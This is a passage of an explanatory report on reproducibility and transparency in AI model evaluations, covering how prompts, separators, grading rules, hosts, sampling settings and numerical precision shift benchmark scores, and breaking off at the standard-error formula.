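# Reproducibility and transparency in evaluations of AI model safety, capability and environmental impact

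## What an evaluation result is and what reproducing it means

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence model is a planned measurement of what the model can do, how it behaves or what resources it uses. Most of the models covered here are large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The result is usually one number. For example, a model might answer 71% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, refuse 96% of a set of harmful requests, or use a third of a watt-hour of electricity on an average prompt. Each number depends on many decisions about wording, software, settings and grading. Transparency means publishing those decisions. Without them, a second team is unlikely to get the same number, and readers have little idea what it shows about the model.

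Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs tasks such as writing software. Companies use the results to choose which model to buy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. Safety evaluations measure how a model behaves. They often report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which a grader judges that an attempt to get round the model's refusals worked. Safety evaluations also include tests of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

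Developers use safety results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must draw up a safety framework before release that states what triggers an evaluation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, so developers can also give the same results to a regulator as evidence. Environmental evaluations measure electricity use, carbon emissions or water use. Buyers can use them to estimate a service's footprint, and governments can use them to plan for power demand.

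Developers publish their own results, called first-party results, in a system card, which accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. Third-party results come from groups independent of the developer, such as university groups or testing companies. Government institutes also run tests. *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the EU. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US agency NIST planned to start testing models in summer 2026 on blind data, meaning questions the developers have not seen. Participation is voluntary, and the agency cautioned against reading too much into early results from a small number of datasets.

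### From one question to a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare models. Suppose a benchmark contains 200 chemistry questions. One asks which gas zinc gives off in hydrochloric acid and offers four options: (A) oxygen, (B) hydrogen, (C) chlorine, (D) carbon dioxide. The benchmark file contains the question, the options and the correct answer, B.

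A harness, the software that runs the test, reads the item and builds a prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt may add an instruction to answer with a single letter, or a few solved examples. The harness then sends the prompt, often over the internet, to a model running on computers that belong to the developer or a hosting company. It also sends the sampling settings, which control how the model generates text. Temperature sets how random the choice of words is, and other settings limit the length of the answer or the amount of reasoning before it. The International Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision.

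Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by writing that zinc displaces hydrogen from the acid, so the answer is B. A grading rule that compares the whole reply with the letter "B" marks it wrong, while one that extracts the chosen option marks it right. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that once evaluators have fixed the labels and metric, any two of them will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions. Explanations are harder to grade because many differently worded answers can be correct. Evaluators often give them to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The International Network tells evaluators to check the judge's marks against human marks on a representative sample.

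The harness may ask the same question several times. If the model gets the zinc question right once in five trials, the item scores 0.2 when the evaluator averages the trials and 0 when the evaluator takes the most common answer. It scores 1 under pass@5, a rule that counts an item as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The headline figure is the mean over all the items:

benchmark score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀₀) / 200

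Each s is the score of one item. If the item scores add up to 142.6, the reported result is 71.3%. Readers cannot tell from that percentage alone which prompt, host and temperature the evaluator used, or how the evaluator combined the trials.

A run record preserves those details by storing the settings, inputs, outputs and grades of one evaluation run. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, the provider and the exact version of the code. These records can remain useful after a model is withdrawn. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had saved 293 raw outputs from tests of open models and could still recompute several analyses from them after the host withdrew four of the eight models in the main ranking.

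Tests of agents also involve a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can, for example, run a program and read the output before it answers. The scaffold is one means of elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. Weak elicitation is a particular worry in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a low score may only reflect the evaluator's lack of effort. The EU code therefore requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows AI risk.

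Elicitation can also inflate a score. An evaluator who tries thirty prompts on the 200 chemistry questions and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with a handful more for early exploration. The published chemistry score would then be based on only 40 to 60 questions, which would make it less precise.

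### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Suppose a system card reports the 71.3%. A week later, the developer's own team runs the same questions with the same setup and gets 71.0%. If the team has stated a margin of one point, the result is repeatable. It is reproducible if a different team, such as a university group, obtains the question file, harness and settings and gets a similar score, such as 70.8%. It is replicable if a new study reaches the same conclusion using its own materials. For example, researchers might write 300 new chemistry questions, build their own software and also find that the model beats its predecessor. Their percentage may be quite different because the questions are different. A result is valid if it measures what its publisher claims and holds outside the test. If the model was trained on the 200 questions, the 71.3% may reflect memory, even though every re-run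 would return about the same figure.

Reproduction is judged within a stated margin because exact agreement is rare. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) gathered 513 pairs of original and re-run scores from studies that had tried to keep all conditions the same. Only 77 pairs (15%) matched exactly. (The review prints 14.03% because its total of 549 includes 36 attempts without a score.) About three-fifths of the differences exceeded 1%, and about a quarter exceeded 5%. These systems are older and simpler than today's models. The review also shows that teams can judge similar results differently when nobody has fixed a margin. Four teams re-ran the same essay-scoring system and found similarly large deviations, but only one called the attempt unsuccessful.

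Laboratory science has an equation for the gap between repeating and reproducing. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes a chemistry textbook in which one student does five titrations in quick succession with the same glassware, and then different people do five in different laboratories. The textbook relates the two spreads as follows:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of repeat measurements within one laboratory, s_L is the spread added by differences between laboratories, and s_R is the total spread across laboratories. If a team's own re-runs have a spread of 0.6 points and differences between teams add 0.8, the spread across teams is 1.0, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.0². A team that reports only its own repeatability will tend to understate how much another team's result may differ from its own.

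Fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" in conflicting ways. Plesser traces one tradition to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom reproducing a result meant running the same software on the same data. Chemists had long used "reproducibility" to mean agreement between different laboratories. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) at first called a result "replicated" when a different team obtained it with the author's materials, and "reproduced" when the team built its own. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions but left the badges on older papers unchanged, so the meaning of a badge depends on whether ACM issued it before or after mid-May 2020.

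The current ACM wording is close to that of the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which ties reproducibility to the original data and code and replicability to new data. Some papers still combine the two ideas. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, for example, defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies. AI evaluators also use the terms loosely. Under a heading about reproducibility, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* calls for evaluations that are "in principle, repeatable" and that others can "replicate". From here on, this report uses these terms as they were used in the chemistry example.

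### Reproducible and still invalid

τ-bench is a benchmark that gives agents customer-service tasks, some of them for an airline. A few tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and decline. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returned an empty response every time. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which managed 35%. An agent that does nothing has no randomness in it, so any team with the same test files should get 38% again. As a measure of customer service the figure is worthless.

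Zhu and colleagues break the problem into two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability in question, and outcome validity requires that the grader awards a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. The empty agent's pass violates task validity, because the agent knows no ticketing rules. Of ten popular agent benchmarks the team examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, so at least four had both.

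A ranking of systems can be reproduced and still be misleading. Belz and colleagues describe a project that rebuilt six systems from a 2018 competition in understanding arguments. One score matched the original exactly, the other five came within 0.036, and the ranking did not change. However, the competition data contained accidental clues to the right answers. The same systems scored much lower on a corrected version, which cast doubt on what the competition had measured.

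Consistency from run to run also doesn't guarantee quality. Sarkar repeatedly asked models to list the structural parts of a prompt. Mistral's largest model, with 675 billion parameters, gave slightly more consistent lists than the company's 8-billion-parameter model (an average overlap of 0.80 against 0.77) but found fewer of the marked parts (84% against 94%). A buyer who ranked models by consistency alone could therefore pick the less accurate one. However, the gap in consistency is well within the margin of error, the task is narrow, and across the seven models with both measurements, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

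Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that weak validity leads to poorly supported scientific claims and to policy without solid evidence. The International Network notes that the EU code lists validity and reproducibility as separate requirements. The two can conflict because keeping test questions private protects validity, by lowering the risk that a model has trained on them, but prevents outside teams from reproducing the score. Those teams can only try to replicate the conclusion with their own questions.

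### Energy figures as measurements

Energy figures need their measurement conditions specified just as much as test scores do, even though a watt-hour has an exact physical definition and a point on a chemistry benchmark has none. Belz and colleagues recommend the vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, because its definitions of repeatability and reproducibility cover any measured quantity. Both terms describe how closely measurements agree under specified conditions, so they apply to electricity per prompt as well as to test scores.

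In an invented example, a company reports that its chatbot uses 0.3 watt-hours per prompt. It divided the 300 kilowatt-hours that its AI chips drew in one day by the million prompts they served. Including the ordinary processors that feed the chips, the spare machines on standby and the cooling might bring the day's total to 500 kilowatt-hours, or 0.5 watt-hours per prompt. Both calculations are correct, but they use different system boundaries. A system boundary is the list of equipment and life-cycle stages whose energy, carbon or water the evaluator counts. It affects the result much as the grading rule affects a benchmark score.

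The company's choice of day also affects the figure, because the mix of requests varies. Long pasted documents take more computation than short questions, and a larger reasoning budget adds more. A second measurement on another day will therefore differ somewhat even if the company changes nothing. Outsiders seldom have access to the meters in the data centre, so they cannot easily reproduce the figure, and a researcher who measures an open model on different hardware is measuring under different conditions. Even an accurate figure may not be valid for every use. An average for short text prompts would badly mislead a buyer who plans to run agents that call the model hundreds of times per task.

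## How prompts, test software and scoring rules change a score

Two teams can ask the same model the same questions and publish scores that differ by several points, or occasionally by tens of points. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, sorts the causes into benchmark setup and model access. Benchmark setup is how the evaluator runs the test, including the prompt and the scoring method. Model access is how the evaluator reaches the model, including the software connection and the company whose computers run it. The evaluator chooses the setup, but a hosting company can change the result without the evaluator noticing.

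### Instructions and chat format

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The questions and options are the same everywhere, so evaluators differ mainly in the template, the fixed text around each question. Epoch AI compared four public implementations and found that each used a different template. One OpenAI template tells the model to think step by step and put its answer letter on the last line in a set format. Another OpenAI template asks only for the letter. The default temperature is 0 in one implementation, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

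Asking the model to reason can help because it writes out intermediate steps before it gives a letter. Asking for a set answer format helps the harness find the letter. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with its reasoning effort set to high. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so the differences may be due to chance. Epoch concludes that the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one. The prompt mattered more for earlier models, and the scaffold still has a large effect for agents.

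None of the leading models compared on GPQA showed a significant difference between the developer's score and Epoch AI's. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. However, the standard error for GPT-5 (the typical size of the chance error) was 2.2 points, so only a gap of more than about 4 points would have counted as significant.

Chat models also need a chat template, which wraps each message in markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends. Developers train a model on one such format, so if a host uses an outdated template, the model receives text in an unfamiliar format. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons hosted models miss their published scores, but does not measure its effect separately. Harnesses may also add a system message, a standing instruction before the conversation. One of OpenAI's harnesses uses a single sentence for older GPT models, a long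 message for two Claude models and no message for reasoning models.

### Worked examples

Many prompts include a few solved questions before the real one, to show the model what kind of answer to give. A separator, such as a line break or a comma, divides these examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators and kept everything else the same. They tested four open chat models with the lm-evaluation-harness, widely used open-source software for testing models. Their main benchmark was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics, on which they also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o.

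| Model | Lowest MMLU score | Highest MMLU score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (line break) | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% ($) | 65.0% (!) | 25 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 29 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) | 16 points |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) | 46 points |

(The paper's summary gives Qwen a difference of 23.5 points, because it leaves out the dollar sign, which has the lowest score in the full results.)

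The largest figure in the table needs some care. GPT-4o scored between 61% and 79% with 28 of the 30 separators, and lower only with the colon (49%) and the question mark (33%). The team also had to extract GPT-4o's answers from its written replies, a step the open models did not require. Some of the low scores may therefore come from correct answers that the software missed.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-challenge, a set of science questions, the four open models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 points. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, their scores varied by 5 to 40 points, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score varied more than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

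To find out why a separator matters, Su and colleagues gave the smaller Llama model a list of paired entries and asked it to look one up. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. They then measured attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. Attention to the correct entry was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. This suggests a clear separator helps the model find the relevant example.

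Adding more examples to the prompt did not eliminate the differences between separators. On a task of sorting bank customers' messages into categories, the smaller Llama model's accuracy could move between 20% and 80% depending on whether the separator was a space or a line break, and large gaps remained as the number of examples rose from two to ten. Naming the separator in the prompt worked better, raising Qwen's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%. For the two Llama models, though, the average rose by only about 3 points, and the gap between the best and worst separators hardly changed.

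Su and colleagues say that the separator alone can put any model in the lead, but their full results support this only if different models may have different separators. When the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen leads on MMLU with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama never leads. This is still a serious problem for a ranking, because an evaluator could change the winner by replacing an exclamation mark with a line break.

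These models date from 2024, and the team put all the examples and the question into one message without trying to get each model's best score. The spread can also be small. After the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on ordinary instruction data, it scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 separators.

### From a reply to a mark

Harnesses score multiple-choice questions in two main ways. In likelihood scoring, the harness treats the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. In exact-match scoring, the model writes a reply, and the harness extracts an answer from it and compares that answer with the correct one.

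Suppose a model is given the zinc question from the previous section. It gives a 4% probability to "B" as its next word, 2% to "A" and 1% each to "C" and "D". The other 92% goes to "The", the start of a full sentence. Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, so it selects B and marks the question right. Under exact match, the mark depends on the rest of the sentence and on whether the harness can extract the letter from it. Likelihood scoring also disadvantages models that depend on written reasoning, because it gives them no chance to reason before answering.

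Evaluators cannot always choose between scoring written answers and scoring probabilities. Su and colleagues had to use written answers for GPT-4o because OpenAI's service did not give them the probabilities. A table comparing open and closed models may therefore contain scores from both methods.

In an early case described in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noticed conflicting MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model from Meta. After a lengthy investigation, they found that the scores came from different harnesses, so the names of the model and benchmark had not been enough to identify the test. IBM Research adds that scores from nominally identical evaluations often differ by as much as 20 points. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a shared format for results, also attributes such discrepancies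 to differences between harnesses. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) cites *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) on whether scores from different setups can be compared at all.

The rule for extracting answers from replies can by itself change a score a great deal. The table below gives ten invented replies to ten multiple-choice questions. Under Rule 1, a reply is correct only if its first line is the correct letter and nothing else. Under Rule 2, the last A, B, C or D that stands alone in the reply is taken as the answer.

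| Question | Correct option | Model's reply | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | varies | the correct letter alone | 4 right | 4 right |
| 5 | B | The answer is B. | wrong | right |
| 6 | A | (A) | wrong | right |
| 7 | D | Helium is a noble gas, so D. | wrong | right |
| 8 | C | C, because B is a salt. | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | B | A | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | A | C fits better than A. | wrong | right |
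| **Score** | | | **40%** | **80%** |

The model's knowledge is the same in both columns. Rule 1 mostly measures whether the model follows a format. Rule 2 gives a more accurate score, but partly by luck. A person reading the replies would also award eight marks, but Rule 2 wrongly rejects the reply to question 8 and wrongly accepts the reply to question 10, so the two errors cancel out in the total.

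Rule 1 resembles a filter in the lm-evaluation-harness that keeps only the first line of a reply. In a preliminary test, Su and colleagues found that this filter did not extract GPT-4o's answers correctly, so they wrote one that looks for phrases such as "the answer is". Two teams that both name this harness may therefore have used different extraction rules.

Math answers are harder to grade because one answer can take many forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) graded answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with both the standard grader and Math-Verify, a tool that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. The study compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruct versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. It counted a problem as solved if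 any of 20 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Version | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | base | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| | instruct | 78.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | base | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| | instruct | 59.8% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | base | 89.8% | 86.0% |
| | instruct | 95.2% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | base | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| | instruct | 94.2% | 88.6% |

After further training, Qwen3-14B seems to lose almost 11 points under the standard grader but less than 1 point under Math-Verify. For Kimi K2, the choice of grader changes which version scores higher, although the gap is only 0.4 points either way. Switching from the standard grader to Math-Verify raises the Qwen instruct score by 6.4 points and lowers the DeepSeek one by 5.8, so an evaluator can't correct for the choice of grader by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

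Published MATH-500 scores for GPT-5 also differ. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives it 99.4% at high reasoning effort, while Vals AI's *MATH 500* gives it 96.0%, or 17 fewer problems correct. Both companies test models independently of the models' developers. Vals AI's *GPT 5* profile also lists high reasoning effort, with the default temperature and a generous output limit. Artificial Analysis states only the effort level alongside its score. Changing the grader shifted the scores of some models above by more than this gap, so grading could explain it, but so could the prompt or chance.

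Reuel and colleagues report a wider range for GPT-5 across three organisations, from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. They think different setups are the likely cause but do not say which settings differed. Artificial Analysis itself publishes a score of 99.4%, and the 98.9% may come from another version of the test or another effort level. They also warn that their name-matching system can treat distinct benchmarks as one. The 14-point range is therefore weak evidence of how much setup matters. Their comparison of "Llama 3.2" scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is similarly weak. Two organisations report 20.9% and 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the organisations may not have tested the same one.

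### Reasoning budgets, output limits and hosts

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and many let the user set how much effort to spend on it. More working usually helps on hard problems. Epoch AI found that this setting does not always reach the model correctly. It sent questions to gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock, a hosting service, through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts. OpenRouter did not pass the correct effort setting to Bedrock, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who tested only the high setting would probably not have noticed.

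The output limit is the maximum length of a reply in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A reply that reaches the limit stops there, often before the final answer, and the harness then marks it wrong. According to Epoch, the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, and some hosts do not allow that many. Other hosts cut replies off earlier than their advertised limit. If the limit cuts off the replies to 20 of the benchmark's 198 questions, and the model would have answered 15 of those 20 correctly, its score falls by 7.6 percentage points.

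Epoch also tested hosts directly by running several popular open models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the host and averaging four runs for each. Scores differed between hosts for every model, though by varying amounts. Some hosts rejected requests because they had received too many, and others returned empty replies. Hosts served newer models such as GLM-4.6 noticeably less well than more established ones such as Qwen3. This is awkward for independent evaluators, who want to publish soon after a release.

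Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong. When it publishes benchmark scores, it normally clears up such errors first, so a careful evaluator would see smaller differences between hosts than this test did. (OpenRouter paid for the tests on its platform, and Epoch says that it kept full editorial control.)

The software connection to a host also affects scores. Most hosts accept requests in a common format that OpenAI introduced, but that format may not support all of a model's features. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points between its own connection and the common format on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. OpenAI reports a difference of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from using its newer format. These are the developers' own figures, and both companies have an interest in people using their connections.

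Evaluators can use the developer's own service as a reference, since the developer has the most reason to run its model properly. However, Epoch notes that these services often have weaker data security than other hosts, so evaluators who want to keep their questions private may prefer another host. They then have to try several and check whether each can match a known score, which makes testing open models slow.

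### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

An evaluator who compares models can give them all the same prompt or look for the prompt that suits each one. The separator results from Su and colleagues show how much this choice can matter:

| Separator on MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break for all | 52.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Exclamation mark for all | 65.0% | 60.2% | 48.0% |
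| Best separator for each | 65.0% | 60.2% | 52.0% |
| Average over all 30 | 49.7% | 43.4% | 39.8% |

In each of the first two rows, every model gets the same prompt, yet the first row shows a near tie and the second puts Qwen 17 points ahead of Llama. A shared prompt may therefore suit one model better than another. But with a shared prompt, an outside team needs only one prompt to reproduce the whole table, and nobody can favour a model by working harder on its prompt.

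Giving each model its own prompt removes the accidental advantage but introduces others. If a developer spends a week on the prompt for its own model and an hour on a rival's, part of the difference in scores reflects the extra work. Epoch AI also warns that adapting the setup to each model can amount to tuning it to the test. The third row of the table is probably somewhat too high for this reason. It would be fairer to tune each setup on questions that aren't in the test, with the same effort for every model.

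A shared prompt is better for comparing models under stated conditions. It suits a company that will put several models behind the same software and does not plan to rewrite its prompts for each. Tuned prompts are better for finding out what a model can do at its best, especially in tests of dangerous capabilities. Epoch makes the same distinction for agents, saying that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that an evaluator who wants to know the limits of current systems should use the leading products.

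An evaluator can also run several reasonable prompts and publish the average and range of the scores. The last row of the table gives these for all 30 separators, and Qwen stays ahead by about 6 points. Few evaluators could afford 30 full runs of an expensive reasoning model, but even three or four prompts would show whether a narrow lead depends on the wording.

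## Why identical runs give different scores, and how to state the uncertainty

An evaluator can fix the prompt, the harness, the host and every setting, run the same test twice and still get two different scores. One cause is sampling, in which the software usually picks each word partly at random. The other is rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can change an answer even when the evaluator has turned the randomness off. Averaging over several runs reduces both effects, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which can be larger than either.

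### Temperature and seeds

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and the software turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and as T falls towards 0 the first token's probability rises towards 100%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

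At higher temperatures, the software draws each token at random according to these probabilities. The draws depend on a series of random-looking numbers that a program generates from a starting number, called the seed. Changing the seed changes the series and often the model's answer.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed. They used MATH-500 and two shorter tests of competition problems, AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on the two shorter tests, where each problem counts for more (3.3 points on AIME'24).

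The upper figure is probably a gap between runs, not a standard deviation. Even if a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 30 independent problems, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. In the team's main results, which use ten seeds for the short tests, no standard deviation exceeds 9.0 points, and most on MATH-500 are below 2 points.

Variation of this size can hide or imitate progress. Several teams had taken a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The developers of one such family, Open-RS, reported gains of 10–15%. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran these models under one setup:

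| Model | AIME'24, mean of ten runs | Standard deviation | AIME'25, mean of ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 28.7% | 4.8 | 22.3% | 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 | 21.3% | 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 | 22.7% | 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 | 24.7% | 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 5.5 | 24.0% | 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 | 30.3% | 4.3 |

In the re-run, none of the Open-RS models improved significantly on the original model. DeepScaleR did, as did other teams' models trained on written-out solutions, so the re-run does not discredit the whole field. The original papers based their scores on between 1 and 64 runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a single high-scoring run can make an ineffective training method appear to work.

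Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made scores more stable but reduced peak accuracy, and that changing the temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each model and then averaging over at least ten seeds on small benchmarks.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it ought to give the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers store numbers with limited precision. BF16, a 16-bit format that many hosts use to run models, can store 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between. This makes the result of a sum depend on its order, as in an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*:

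| Order of addition | First sum | Stored as | Second sum | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | about 0.0043 | 1.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1.0016 | 1 | 1.0027 | 1 |

In the first row, the two small numbers are added together first, and their sum is just big enough to make the total round up. In the second row, each is added to the large number separately and is too small to change the rounded result. FP32, a 32-bit format, also rounds, but its errors are far smaller, and it gives the same result in both orders here.

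A model performs a huge number of such additions for every token. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in order to the many parallel threads of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this explanation. The company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and expected identical results, because the standard software for running models adds in a fixed order when the inputs are the same.

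They argue that runs differ because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. An evaluator who sends the same question at a quiet hour and a busy one may therefore get different answers. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. Repeated runs matched exactly when they processed one request at a time on one GPU in one number format.

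A small rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding produced "know" in one answer and "have" in the other. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the two answers may then follow different lines of reasoning for thousands of tokens and reach different results.

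Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME'24 across the 12 settings, in percentage points.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
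| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, with somewhat finer steps than BF16. The reasoning models' scores vary more because their answers are much longer and near-ties between tokens are more common. For the first model, 9.15 points is as much variation as tossing a coin for each of the 30 problems would produce. Scores on larger tests vary much less. On MATH-500, more than 90% of the same model's BF16 answers diverged at some point between settings, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point.

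Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware, using six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Between 49% and 100% of the answers differed in at least one token. In one coding test, a Qwen model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26% of the problems, but its programs got the same pass or fail result on 98%.

The same Qwen model scored 27% on 100 school maths problems at BF16 precision and 28% at FP16. However, the results differed on 19 problems, with 9 right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. The model was weak at this task, partly because the test left out its usual chat format. A Llama model that scored 66% with its own chat format had different results on only 2% of problems. Nobody has shown how often results change this way in the much larger models that companies now sell.

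### What identical answers cost

Running everything in FP32 removes nearly all of the variation, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers in their test diverged.

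Du and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown, 38%, when they ran all calculations in FP32. They also tried recalculating just the model's last step when the two leading tokens were nearly tied. This added less than 4% to the running time and raised the share of identical answers on the maths problems from 41% to 63% for one small model. The benefit vanished at batches of eight or more, so the method suits a laboratory re-run better than a busy commercial server.

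Thinking Machines propose keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. This is somewhat slower, because the fastest way to split a sum depends on the batch size. In all these cases the host has to make the change. An evaluator who rents access to a closed model usually can't choose its number format or see its batches.

Identical answers are also limited evidence of a model's accuracy, because a second team using the same fixed seed and exact arithmetic can reproduce a score that was high by luck. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators with enough computing resources sample at a temperature above 0, run the test several times and publish the mean with error bars. They recommend FP32 for evaluators who publish a single greedy run. Averaging also reduces the variation caused by rounding differences. Across six hardware settings, the first model's average AIME'24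 score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs per setting and 0.4 with 64.

### The standard error of a score

If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly in one run, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

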